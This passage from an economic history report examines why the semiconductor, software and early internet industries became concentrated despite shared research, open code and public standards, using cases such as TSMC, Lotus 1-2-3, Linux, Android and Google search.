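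Lee does not say how much each force matters, so the framework can account for almost any outcome after the fact. All three industries rely on patents, so comparing them cannot show what would happen without patents. Lee does not claim that patent-heavy industries are more concentrated than others. The count of mergers is more solid. Established companies kept buying new ones that brought new science, and of the 261 companies that had registered at least one new drug since 1950, 137 had disappeared through mergers or acquisitions by 2009 and 19 had gone into liquidation.

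## Chip factories: shared research and rising capital costs

Chipmaking has lost most of its leading manufacturers since its open beginning in the 1950s, even though companies kept sharing research long after Bell's courses ended. Only three companies, Intel, Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now make the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs.

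### What chipmakers kept sharing

Some of the most valuable results appeared in journals and at conferences. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking a transistor while keeping it working, mainly by reducing its dimensions and voltage together. At a conference the next year, Intel's Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. Khan's *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017) describes these two publications as the blueprints that the industry followed for several decades.

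Progress was so predictable that companies could plan it together. In 1992 the American industry's trade association took over a public roadmap, which projected what each new generation of chips would need up to fifteen years ahead. The Japanese, Korean and European associations joined in 1998. Equipment makers and universities chose research projects to fit the roadmap. The roadmap covered the tools and materials everyone would need, but not any company's own manufacturing recipes.

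Rivals were much less willing to share those recipes. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, to recover ground lost to Japan. The federal government gave it $100 million a year, which the members matched. SEMATECH built an advanced factory in Austin, Texas, but according to Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors*, the members guarded their own processes and could not agree on what to research there. SEMATECH then turned to helping American equipment makers improve their machines. In a similar Japanese program in the 1970s, members had spent 80 to 85 percent of the budget in their own laboratories, and the program mainly strengthened equipment suppliers such as Nikon and Canon.

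Helping suppliers seems to have worked. Chipmakers cut many chips from each silicon disc, or wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. Japan's lead in yield fell from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991, and by 1993 American companies again had the largest share of world chip sales. Khan attributes only part of this recovery to SEMATECH, because American companies had also moved into more profitable chips and trade policy had changed.

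Knowledge also spread when chipmakers bought the same machines. IBM spent decades on the basic research needed to use copper for the wiring inside chips. Within a few years of its success, companies that had done no such research were using copper too.

### The price of a leading factory

General Transistor started in 1954 with $105,000. The table shows the rough cost of a leading factory since 1980 and how many companies could make the most advanced chips.

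| Period | Cost of a leading factory | Companies at the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1980 | $200 million | 16 (memory chips only, 1979) |
| Early 1990s | $1 billion | No comparable count |
| 2001–2005 | $3–4 billion | 29 (2001) |
| 2010–2015 | $3.5–14 billion | 8 (2015) |
| 2017–2026 | $10–20 billion | 3 (logic chips only) |

The two earliest costs come from The Fab's *Running Faster?*, an unsigned online history. Those for 2003 and 2005 come from trade-press reports collected in the University of Kiel's *Costs of Chip Production*, and the latest range comes from ICLE, an American think tank. The factories differ in size and the counts differ in scope, so the table is reliable only for the broad trend. The fall from 29 companies to 8 is the most reliable part because both numbers come from the same research firm.

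Moore also popularized a rule, which he credited to the investor Arthur Rock, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. At that rate, if a factory cost $200 million in 1980, a new one would have cost about $100 billion by 2016. In 2017 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, estimated that the company's next leading factory would cost a little over $15 billion, which implies that costs had doubled about every six years.

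Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, thought that total factory costs gave the wrong impression. Toshiba had just announced an $8.5 billion memory factory, but it was more than twice the usual size, and factory costs per wafer had been flat for twenty years. Flat costs per wafer are good for chip buyers but don't help a newcomer much, since it has to pay for a whole factory of efficient size before it can sell anything.

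### Why the cost favors the largest producer

Suppose a factory costs $15 billion, stays at the frontier for five years and can process 38,000 wafers a month, about the size of a leading-edge plant in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022). If the factory is always full, the plant and equipment cost about $6,600 per wafer. If each wafer holds 300 chips and 80 percent of them work, that is $27 per working chip. A rival with an identical factory that is half full, and where only 40 percent of the chips work, pays $110 per working chip.

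Published research can't close most of that gap. Engineers raise yields largely by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps, so the company with the most orders learns fastest, and its higher yields then bring in more orders. Samsung has been on the wrong side of this for years. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* dates its yield problems to the 7-nanometer generation, and Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) still names yield as the key to winning orders at 2 nanometers. (These names no longer measure any part of the chip, and Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Silicon Triangle*, warn that different companies' names don't match.)

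Customers can't easily move to a lagging factory even if it cuts its prices. Designers fit each chip to one manufacturer's process, using files the manufacturer supplies, and IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the design time for an advanced AI chip at a year or longer.

The leader also has to pay for new plant and equipment with every generation of chips. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on them, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), but its high revenue makes this easier to bear. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives quarterly sales of $40.2 billion for TSMC and $3.26 billion for Samsung's contract business. A $15 billion factory equals about five weeks of sales for TSMC and about fourteen months for Samsung's contract business, though Samsung can also draw on its profits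 from memory chips and phones.

In the third quarter of 2021, TSMC had 53.1 percent of the contract chipmaking market, according to TrendForce figures reported in Jeong's *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*. By the second quarter of 2026, sales by the ten largest contract manufacturers had nearly doubled, and TSMC's share had risen to 72.5 percent. This fits Sutton's quality race, in which a growing market does not make more room for newcomers.

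### Who is left

Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75 percent of contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6.4 percent and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, 5 percent. The HHI for this market is about 5,700, more than three times the American threshold for high concentration. These figures exclude Intel because it mostly makes its own processors. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng 2026) forecasts a 44 percent share for TSMC in 2026 on a broader measure that also counts companies that make non-memory chips in their own factories.

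The number of companies that supply the most important machines has fallen even further. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern onto the wafer, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength prints finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines, and ICLE puts the price of its newest model at more than $400 million.

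ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography machines also grew out of shared research. Several consortia were working on EUV in the early 2000s, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung each bought a stake in ASML to concentrate the work there. This helped make EUV practical. All three companies can buy the machines, so ASML's monopoly does not explain why TSMC is so far ahead of the other two.

### Leaders who fell

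High costs did not always protect the leading companies. American companies held as much as 95 percent of the market for the first generation of DRAM, the standard memory chip, but never more than 2 percent for the generation that appeared around 1990. In the late 1970s, a recession and production problems delayed the American leaders, which gave Japanese companies an opportunity. By 1985, prices had fallen so far that all but two of the American companies selling DRAM on the open market left the business.

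The Japanese companies did not need the Americans to publish their methods. They had bought licenses from American chipmakers, and Japan's research program spent between a quarter and a third of its money on American equipment. They were also large electronics companies that could pay for new factories out of their other businesses, which most of their American rivals could not do. Langlois adds that they already excelled at mass production, the skill that mattered most for a standard chip.

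The Japanese lead did not last either. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States set minimum prices for memory chips, and the high profits attracted companies from Korea and Taiwan. By the mid-1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM producer. Both changes of leader favored companies with a lot of money, whereas small American firms had succeeded twenty years earlier.

Intel's fall is harder to explain by cost. It led the industry in logic chips by about three years, then lost the lead at its 10-nanometer generation. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons, including that Intel did not adopt EUV. Intel had the money and had been a shareholder in ASML since 2012, so this looks like a bad technical choice. Intel's fall shows that a rival could take the lead, though TSMC, founded in 1987, needed about three decades to do so.

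The order of the leading chipmakers could change again. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) found that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, but TSMC's share of contract chipmaking still rose.

### Designers without factories

TSMC took the lead with a business that opened chip design to newcomers. In 1987, when most chip companies ran their own factories, TSMC, then unknown, offered to make chips for anyone. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC, known as foundries, can keep an expensive factory busy by combining orders from many customers whose demand rises and falls at different times. Those customers can design chips without paying for a factory.

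Some companies designed chips without owning a factory before TSMC existed. About two-thirds of the American chip companies founded between 1978 and 1987 had no factory, and the early ones rented spare capacity from established chipmakers. Better design software helped by letting designers check whether a factory could make their chip. Macher, Mowery and Di Minin, in *Semiconductors*, count 640 companies in 2002 that designed chips but did not make them, 475 of them in the United States. Companies of this kind increased their share of industry revenue from just under 4 percent in 1994 to more than 15 percent in 2004. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom all grew this way.

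Permission and know-how also mattered in chipmaking. In the 1980s and 1990s, American, Japanese and European chipmakers supplied manufacturing processes to the new foundries in Taiwan and Singapore, often in return for a guaranteed supply of chips. Macher and colleagues conclude that such licensing helped both designers and manufacturers enter the industry.

In Teece's terms, the foundries turned a specialized asset into one that newcomers could rent. That made chip design far more open than chipmaking, but designers now depend on very few suppliers. In 2026 TSMC's most advanced lines were fully booked and it was raising prices. Entry into design also slowed. From 2007 to 2011 only 36 new chip companies received their first venture funding, compared with 44 in 2003 alone, though the financial crisis probably contributed.

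A manufacturer can also stay in business without making the most advanced chips. From 2013, companies began to report at conferences that each transistor cost more to make in the newest generations, although Intel disputed this for its own chips. Many customers therefore stayed with older processes, which still suit cars, sensors and power supplies. To make chips with these processes, a company can buy a used factory for much less than a new one.

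### Capital, secrecy and export controls

Secrecy probably did not cause most of the fall in the number of leading manufacturers, from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. The industry was still publishing its roadmap and running its consortia during those years, and the large cuts in sharing came late in the period or after it. SEMATECH stopped operating as a separate organization, and the American trade association sponsored its last roadmap in July 2016. Khan thinks consolidation was a major reason for these cuts, because it left fewer companies with an interest in common research. But membership of the industry's university research program had been falling since the 1990s, so less sharing and fewer companies may have reinforced each other.

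Process recipes stayed secret, and that must have helped the leaders to some extent. If TSMC published its recipes, Samsung and Intel would gain a lot because they already have the factories, machines and engineers. SMIC would gain less because it lacks some of the machines. A start-up would still need more than $10 billion and several years of practice.

Export controls came too late to explain the decline in the number of companies at the frontier. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and the United States imposed broad limits on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, when only three companies were left. The controls depend on the industry already being concentrated. CSET's *AI Chips* says they are possible because the supply chain for leading-edge chips is located in the United States and a few allied democracies.

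They do make it harder for a Chinese company to become the fourth. China has put tens of billions of dollars into its chip industry, so SMIC is less short of capital than most would-be entrants. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* lists experienced staff as a separate requirement, and reports that corruption and waste have reduced the value of the government's main investment fund. SMIC therefore struggles at the frontier partly because it cannot buy the machines it needs and partly because it has not had time to gain experience. Its revenue still rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to just over $3 billion, nearly as much as Samsung's contract business, helped by strong demand from customers in China.

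## Software: open code and control of interfaces

Writing a program takes no factory, so the capital costs that reduced the number of chipmakers hardly apply to software. A software company can also sell a program while keeping its source code, the text that programmers write, secret. The spreadsheet market changed leaders twice in about ten years while every major product kept its code closed, even though software is where secrecy should work best if it protects leaders at all.

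### Spreadsheets

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, in 1979. *Major Markets*, a chapter by economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, recounts what followed. Lotus 1-2-3 appeared in January 1983 at $495, about twice VisiCalc's price, and was outselling VisiCalc by October. In 1985 Lotus bought VisiCalc and took it off the market. Microsoft brought Excel to Windows in late 1987, and within several years Excel had overtaken 1-2-3.

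This was hard to predict from measures of concentration. *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018) reports that Lotus had 66 percent of spreadsheet revenue in 1991, Microsoft 19 percent and Borland's Quattro 11 percent. Those shares give an HHI of about 4,800, far above the modern threshold for high concentration, yet Lotus was about to lose its lead.

Rivals didn't need Lotus's code to reproduce its features. Anyone who bought the program could study them, and a good team could write its own code to do the same things, though this took Borland's engineers nearly three years. Patents didn't prevent this kind of copying at first. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software*, VisiCalc had no patent because the United States rarely granted software patents until after a 1981 Supreme Court ruling.

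Many businesses had written macros, small programs that run a series of spreadsheet commands. These were harder to move to a rival program, because a macro written for 1-2-3 failed in a program with different commands. Borland therefore copied the whole menu structure of 1-2-3, with its 469 commands, but none of the code. Lotus sued and won in a trial court in 1992, and Borland removed the menus. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1995. Judge Stahl (1995), in *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc.*, compared the menus to the buttons on a video recorder, which users must press to work the machine, and held that copyright did not cover them. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1996, which left that ruling in place. By then most buyers had moved to Windows, so the right to imitate Lotus's interface came too late to help Borland much.

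New operating systems gave challengers their best chances. Lotus 1-2-3 arrived soon after the IBM PC, but the new machine alone didn't doom VisiCalc. *VisiCorp History*, an insider's account, reports that VisiCalc's IBM version brought in more money than any other, and blames its decline on competition and a feud between its publisher and its developers. Windows hurt Lotus more than the IBM PC had hurt VisiCalc. Microsoft had been making a graphical spreadsheet for the Macintosh since 1985, while Lotus had neglected that market. Lotus bet on OS/2, an operating system that failed, and its slow first Windows version was largely a translation of the old text-based program. In ten years of magazine comparisons that included all three main spreadsheets, 1-2-3 won once.

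Turnover then stopped, and Excel has now led for about three decades. Because Microsoft owned the operating system, it no longer risked being unprepared for another company's new one. It released Windows 95 and a matching version of Office on the same day, and competitors were slow to follow. Office also bundled Excel with a word processor. People who valued one highly tended to value the other, and Gandal and colleagues estimate from a simulation that selling them together raised Microsoft's profits by 75 to 80 percent. In the simulation, bundling also took sales from companies that offered only one of the two, but consumers gained overall.

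Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that customers were locked in. Excel's share rose steadily instead of jumping once it passed some critical size, and the average price that makers received for a spreadsheet fell by more than 80 percent between 1988 and 1997, to about $50. But their evidence comes from years when Excel was the challenger. It shows that a better product could displace a leader that had fallen behind on a new operating system, which is easier than displacing the company that owns the operating system.

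### Unix and Linux

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the Unix operating system at Bell Labs in 1969. The 1956 decree that freed Bell's patents also kept AT&T out of the software business, so AT&T licensed Unix to universities cheaply, with the source code and no support. Students learned to change it, and the University of California, Berkeley, distributed its own improved version. Bill Joy, who wrote much of that version, co-founded Sun Microsystems, which entered the computer business in 1982 against much larger firms.

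AT&T tightened its terms as Unix became valuable. Its 1979 license forbade universities to teach from the source code. When the breakup of its telephone monopoly took effect in 1984, AT&T could sell software freely, and it began marketing Unix as a commercial product. Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and others had licensed the code and sold their own variants, often on their own chips. Programs written for one variant often needed changes to run on another, so a customer who wanted to leave Sun faced some of the same trouble as a company with many Lotus macros.

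Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, set out in 1983 to write a free replacement for Unix called GNU. His General Public License lets anyone use, change and sell the code, but a company that distributes a changed version must release that version's source code on the same terms. This rule prevented computer makers from closing GNU as they had closed their versions of Unix. GNU still lacked a working kernel, the core program that manages the hardware, when Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released one named Linux in 1991. He soon adopted Stallman's license.

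Linux let companies replace Unix machines with cheap servers that used the same kind of Intel chips as personal computers. Windows offered the same saving, so Linux wasn't the only reason companies moved away from Unix. In 2005, customers spent slightly more on Windows servers than on Unix servers for the first time, with each total a little under $18 billion, according to the research firm IDC. Linux server revenue was much lower, partly because customers could install Linux free on machines they had bought without an operating system. By November 2017, Linux ran all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. It also runs most of the internet, according to *Architectures of Participation* in Issues in Science and Technology.

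The companies that sold proprietary Unix did badly. Silicon Graphics filed for bankruptcy in 2006 and again in 2009, Oracle bought a much weakened Sun in 2010, and HP's successor ended standard support for its Unix at the end of 2025. IBM still sells its version, but it had protected itself by backing Linux early.

No newcomer selling Linux took over their revenue. Red Hat, the most successful such company, first reached $1 billion in annual revenue in fiscal 2012, whereas Sun, which sold computers as well as software, had taken in about $18 billion in its best year. Customers presumably kept much of the difference. Some of it went to Intel, which made more than nine in ten server processors by the mid-2010s.

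### IBM's patent pledge

Anyone could read and use the Linux code, but others might hold patents on what it did. The danger seemed real in March 2003, when the SCO Group, which claimed rights to Unix, sued IBM for $1 billion over code it said IBM had copied into Linux. IBM countersued, and in January 2005 it promised not to enforce 500 of its software patents against anyone making or using open-source software. Other companies pledged another 29 patents.

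Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, tested whether this brought in new products. They sorted the pledged patents into 33 software markets, such as databases and network security, and followed 2,054 American start-ups from 1999 to 2009. They counted a start-up's first open-source product in a market as an entry, and found 242 entries by 85 firms. They compared entry within each market over time, controlling for sales growth and for the number, quality and age of the market's other patents.

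In the main estimate, a 10 percent increase in a market's pledged patents, weighted by the number of claims in each, was associated with 1.6 percent more open-source entry. At that rate, doubling the weighted number of patents would be associated with about 12 percent more entry. The table gives estimates for the same 10 percent increase in different kinds of markets, across several versions of the analysis.

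| Kind of market | Low end (10th percentile) | High end (90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much new inventions build on earlier ones | 0.6–1.3% | 4.0–5.5% |
| How far a few companies hold the important patents | 0–1.7% | 1.5–2.7% |

The pledge mattered most where entrants would have struggled to invent around existing patents. The difference by patent ownership is less certain because it weakens in some versions of the analysis.

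IBM chose which patents to pledge, and it may have favored markets that were about to grow. Two findings make this less likely to explain the whole result. Entry did not rise faster in the affected markets before 2003, when IBM began defending Linux, and the pledge had no clear effect on start-ups' closed-source products, which it didn't cover. But Wen and colleagues can't separate the pledge's effect from that of IBM's other actions, which included a legal defense fund for Linux users. They also measured product launches by existing start-ups, not how well those products sold. Strong sales would have posed little threat to IBM, which made its money from large computers, services and proprietary programs that ran on Linux.

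### Android

Google bought the company behind Android in 2005, and by July 2018 about 80 percent of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) explains that Google publishes the source code of each new version under an open-source license, so anyone can change it and release the result, called a fork. But the open code covers only the basic features of an operating system. It leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, where most users get all their other apps. It also leaves out Google's proprietary application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' apps use Google's software. An app that depends on these APIs may not work properly on a fork.

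Phone makers that wanted Google's apps had to sign contracts with it.

| Contract | What Google offered | What Google required | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution agreement | License for the Play Store | Pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser | Courts upheld the finding of abuse |
| Anti-fragmentation agreement | Licenses for the Play Store and Google Search | Sell no devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved | Courts upheld the finding of abuse |
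| Revenue-share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Pre-install no rival search service on an agreed range of devices | General Court annulled the finding in 2022 |

The anti-fragmentation agreement did most to limit the value of the open code. It barred a phone maker from trying a fork on one model while keeping the Play Store on the others. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, concluding that forks had been a credible threat to Google and that the contracts protected its dominance in search. The General Court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion when it annulled the finding on revenue sharing, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026.

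In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that people tend to stay with apps already on their phones, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained their choices. It also decided that the Commission didn't have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling therefore establishes that the contracts were liable to restrict competition, but not how many rivals they kept out.

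Huawei's experience better shows what the open code is worth by itself. In May 2019 the US government restricted trade with Huawei, which stopped Google from licensing its apps for the company's new phones. Huawei could still use open Android. Over the following months its phone sales fell abroad but rose in China, where phones already came without Google's store and manufacturers ran their own. Patriotic buying may have contributed to the rise in China. Only the first year is informative, because American limits on chips hurt Huawei everywhere from 2020. That year's sales suggest that access to the code was enough for a phone maker only where Google did not control the apps.

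### Selling other people's code

Companies that made open-source databases and similar tools had a different problem. They gave away their programs and charged for support or extra features, but cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could sell the same programs as a service. In 2015 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, began selling a search program called Elasticsearch this way. *Architectures of Participation* relays reports that AWS was soon making more money from the program than Elastic, the company that wrote it. The license allowed AWS to sell the service, and AWS already had data centers and customers.

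Elastic sued AWS in 2019, but only over the name of AWS's service. AWS renamed the service, and the two companies ended the case in February 2022. By about then, at least eight database companies had adopted more restrictive licenses to stop cloud providers from reselling their work, according to Issues in Science and Technology. MongoDB was an early example in 2018, Elastic changed its license in 2021, and Redis followed in 2024.

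A new license applies only to new versions of a program, so others can keep developing the last open version as a separate program, or fork. AWS did this with Elasticsearch, creating OpenSearch, and AWS, Google and others backed a similar fork of Redis called Valkey. Elastic began offering an open-source license again in 2024, and Redis did so in 2025. The right to fork protected users from a program's owner, as intended, but the users best able to exercise it here were among the largest companies in the world.

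Google has used open software to compete with Amazon, the leader in cloud computing. In 2015 it donated Kubernetes, its system for running packaged programs on different companies' machines, to a nonprofit foundation. Google's cloud business was much smaller than Amazon's, so it had more to gain than to lose from software that made it easier for customers to switch providers. Hundreds of companies now sell services based on Kubernetes. Amazon is one of them, which shows that the tactic is limited because a market leader can adopt the open software too.

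### When a large company joins

Open projects can thrive after large companies adopt them. Haese and Peukert studied what happened after Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium, the open-source core of Google's Chrome. Many new contributors joined the project, people reported more security flaws, and developers fixed more of them. They then examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub. After a company began contributing, contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year, whether a company or a community ran the project.

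Companies may prefer to join projects that are already gaining attention, so some of this growth might have happened anyway. Contributions also measure work on the code, not influence over its direction. Nearly every major browser now uses Chromium, and Google is still its dominant sponsor. Sharing Chromium has made browsers cheaper to build, and OpenAI used it for the browser it released in October 2025. But Haese and Peukert warn that a shared core can become a chokepoint if its main sponsor's interests change, as happened with Elasticsearch.

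### Where the profit goes

A simple example shows the economics behind these cases. Suppose a customer will pay up to 100 for a working phone system, which needs an operating system and an app store, and extra copies of both cost almost nothing. If a different company controls each part, the two companies divide the 100. If the operating system becomes free but the store has no rival, the store's owner can take up to 100. If the operating system is free and several stores compete, the store's price also falls toward zero, and the customer keeps nearly all of the 100. So who benefits from the free operating system depends on whether the app store has rivals.

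Linux came closest to the competitive case because many companies made servers, though Intel's control of the chips gave it a share of the profit. Android was closer to the case where one company captures most of the profit, which Google did mainly through search advertising. Elastic's software depended on cloud computers, and AWS owned those. Open-weight AI models raise the same issue because someone has to supply the computers that run them.

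Large companies often open code to sell more of something else, which is also why IBM backed Linux. Newcomers who build on that code benefit, but those who want to replace the company that released it still have to find another app store, other data centers or another way to reach users.

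## The early internet: open protocols, then control of data and users

No company controlled access to users on the early internet. Any computer on the network could exchange data with any other, so a start-up with a server could reach everyone online without asking permission. In the 1990s newcomers took over one online market after another this way. Google was one of them, and its founders published its best-known method the year they started the company. Google has led web search for more than twenty years.

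### Standards anyone could read and use

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that the US Defense Department paid for. In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student working on it, sent out the first Request for Comments (RFC), a technical note that, as the name suggests, other people were welcome to improve. Thousands more followed, and anyone could read them for free. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting separate networks. It developed into TCP/IP, the pair of protocols (rules for exchanging data) that the internet still runs on. IP carries small packets of data from one network to the next, while TCP checks that all the packets have arrived and puts them back in order. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983.

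TCP/IP's main competitor, OSI, was also a public standard, developed by the International Organization for Standardization. Several governments, including that of the United States, told their agencies to buy products that used it. But the organization charged for its documents, and its committees worked slowly. TCP/IP came with tested code. The Defense Department paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build it into Berkeley's version of Unix, and Berkeley later let anyone reuse the networking code, even in products for sale. Since both standards were public, TCP/IP probably won more because it had working code that anyone could reuse than because its standard was open.

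### Closed services, Gopher and the web

Many people first went online through closed services. CompuServe and AOL ran their own computers and decided which businesses could reach their subscribers. From the early 1980s, France's state telephone operator gave away millions of Minitel terminals, which were small screens with keyboards. Outside companies ran most of Minitel's thousands of services, but the operator decided which companies to admit, billed the customers and kept part of the money. Many of these companies did well because the operator collected their payments, whereas early websites had difficulty getting paid.

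AOL connected its subscribers to the web in the mid-1990s and prospered for some years by selling internet access, even as the internet was replacing AOL's own service. It took over CompuServe's subscribers in 1998 and had more than 20 million of its own by 2000. Minitel shut down in 2012.

In 1992, far more people used Gopher than the web. Gopher, which the University of Minnesota had released in 1991, let people browse documents on distant computers by choosing from menus. In early 1993 the university announced that it would charge businesses for its Gopher server software. It published the protocol as an RFC that March, so anyone could still read how Gopher worked, but companies worried that they might owe fees even if they wrote their own version. Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web at the European physics laboratory CERN, later recalled developers asking whether CERN would charge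 for the web too. On April 30, 1993, CERN put its web software into the public domain, giving up all rights to the code.

Web traffic passed Gopher traffic the next year. Both systems were public and did similar jobs, but the difference in permission may not fully explain the shift, because in the same months a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a web browser that was easy to install and showed pictures next to text. Gopher traffic also grew about tenfold during 1993, so the fee did not drive users away at once. The fee probably mattered more to companies deciding which system to build on.

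### A browser against an operating system

Marc Andreessen, who had helped write Mosaic as a student, co-founded Netscape in April 1994, and the company released its Navigator browser that December. By 1996 Navigator had about 80 percent of the market. Microsoft started late, but it could use the same open web standards as Netscape. It licensed Mosaic's code through Spyglass and released Internet Explorer in August 1995.

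Microsoft fought Netscape's browser because software written for the browser instead of for Windows would run on any operating system, and Windows would lose its main advantage. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, built it into Windows and barred PC makers from removing it. In March 1996, a day after AOL announced a deal with Netscape, AOL agreed to make Internet Explorer its standard browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop. By 1998 the two browsers had roughly equal market shares, and by 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market.

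Netscape released Navigator's source code in March 1998, but this did not stop the browser's decline. AOL bought Netscape a year later and still gave its own subscribers Internet Explorer. The code eventually became Firefox, which took a substantial share of the market from Microsoft only after 2004.

Besides its distribution problem, Netscape had code that had become hard to maintain, and reviewers came to rate Internet Explorer at least as highly as Navigator. In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by closing off Netscape's best ways of reaching users, but threw out an order to break up the company. The court did not decide how well Netscape would otherwise have done. Netscape's experience still counts against the idea that open knowledge protects entrants, because the open standards and licensed code also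 helped Microsoft, a much larger company, catch up.

### Search engines and PageRank

Leadership in search was even less stable. Yahoo and Excite began as projects by Stanford students, and Lycos came from Carnegie Mellon University. The computer maker Digital Equipment launched AltaVista in December 1995, and it soon became one of the most popular search engines. Several of these companies then became portals, home pages that added news, email and shopping so that visitors would stay. Yahoo hired a series of companies to supply its search results, and in 2000 it chose Google. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026), whose institute filed briefs against Google in court, still credits the company with winning the market by making a better tool.

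Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published their method in 1998 as graduate students at Stanford. Earlier engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. PageRank also treats each link as a vote, which counts for more if it comes from an important page that links to few others. In its usual form, for N pages,

PR(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q)/L(q),

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. PR(p) is the share of time a person would spend on page p if they followed a random link 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. Suppose page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The formula gives C 40 percent, A 39 percent and B 21 percent. A and B have one incoming link each, but A's comes from the top page, which links nowhere else.

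Rivals could read the published research on PageRank but could not freely use the method, because Stanford had applied for a patent in January 1998 and gave Google an exclusive license. The patent did not stop others from ranking pages by their links in different ways. Jon Kleinberg of Cornell published a different method at about the same time. Robin Li had patented another, and in 2000 he co-founded Baidu, which became China's leading search engine. Yahoo replaced Google's results with its own in 2004, and Microsoft launched its own engine soon afterward. All the patents on PageRank had expired by late 2019, but Google's share of searches stayed close to its peak. By then PageRank was only one of many signals Google used, so the expired patents gave rivals little they still needed.

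Google also published papers in 2003 and 2004 on how it stored and processed huge amounts of data across thousands of cheap computers. Programmers used the papers to write Hadoop, a free system that did similar work. Yahoo became Hadoop's main backer, and by 2008 was using it to help build its web index. The papers had given Google's closest rival useful technology at little cost. But in 2009 Yahoo agreed to give up its own search engine and use results from Microsoft's Bing.

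### Clicks, advertising and defaults

Two sets of figures show how Google's share of American searches grew, but they are not comparable because the measurement firm comScore and the court in a later antitrust case counted searches differently.

| Year | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | about 35% | about 30% | about 15% | comScore |
| 2009 | about 65% | 17% | 11% | comScore |
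| 2009 | 80% | not given | not given | Court |
| 2020 | 89% | under 3% | 6% | Court |

Market shares in 2020 give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 8,000, more than four times the threshold for high concentration. Google's share on phones was almost 95 percent.

Much of what outsiders know about Google's lead in search comes from the antitrust suit that the US Justice Department and a group of states filed in October 2020. Amit Mehta, the federal judge who heard the case, published his findings in August 2024. He found that Google had the best search engine, had hired skilled engineers and had made shrewd decisions, but that its success also gave it advantages that rivals could not match through skill alone.

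One was data about what people click on. Suppose people click on a search result 10 percent of the time. If Google has shown it 900 times, it can estimate that rate to within about 1 percentage point (one standard error). At the 2020 shares, Microsoft would have shown it only about 60 times and could estimate the rate only to within about 4 points. Google could then usually tell that a page with a 13 percent click rate is better, while Microsoft usually couldn't. Both companies have plenty of data on searches a thousand times as common, so the gap matters most for rare searches, and there are a great many of those. Mehta cited an analysis of 3.7 million different search phrases in which 93 percent appeared only on Google and about 5 percent only on Bing.

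A search engine's web index, its stored record of pages, is expensive to build and keep up to date. Clicks and queries also help with this, because they show which pages people want and which need checking often. Outsiders can't get this information from published research on ranking.

Advertising brought in the money. GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, began auctioning search ads in 1998, charging advertisers for each click. Google adopted a similar system in 2002 and improved it by also considering how likely people were to click on each ad. Overture sued over its patents, and Google settled in 2004 by giving shares to Yahoo, which had bought Overture. So the leader in search took an important part of its business from a smaller rival's public idea. Google's larger audience then attracted more advertisers, whose bids raised the price of each click.

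Google used some of this money to pay other companies to make it the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless someone changes the setting. It paid $26.3 billion in 2021, most of it to Apple. Rivals found these payments hard to match because they earned less from each search. Suppose Google earns $60 from every thousand searches and a smaller engine earns $20. If Google pays a browser company 36 percent of its revenue, the company gets $21.60 per thousand searches, which is more than the smaller engine earns in total from the same number of searches.

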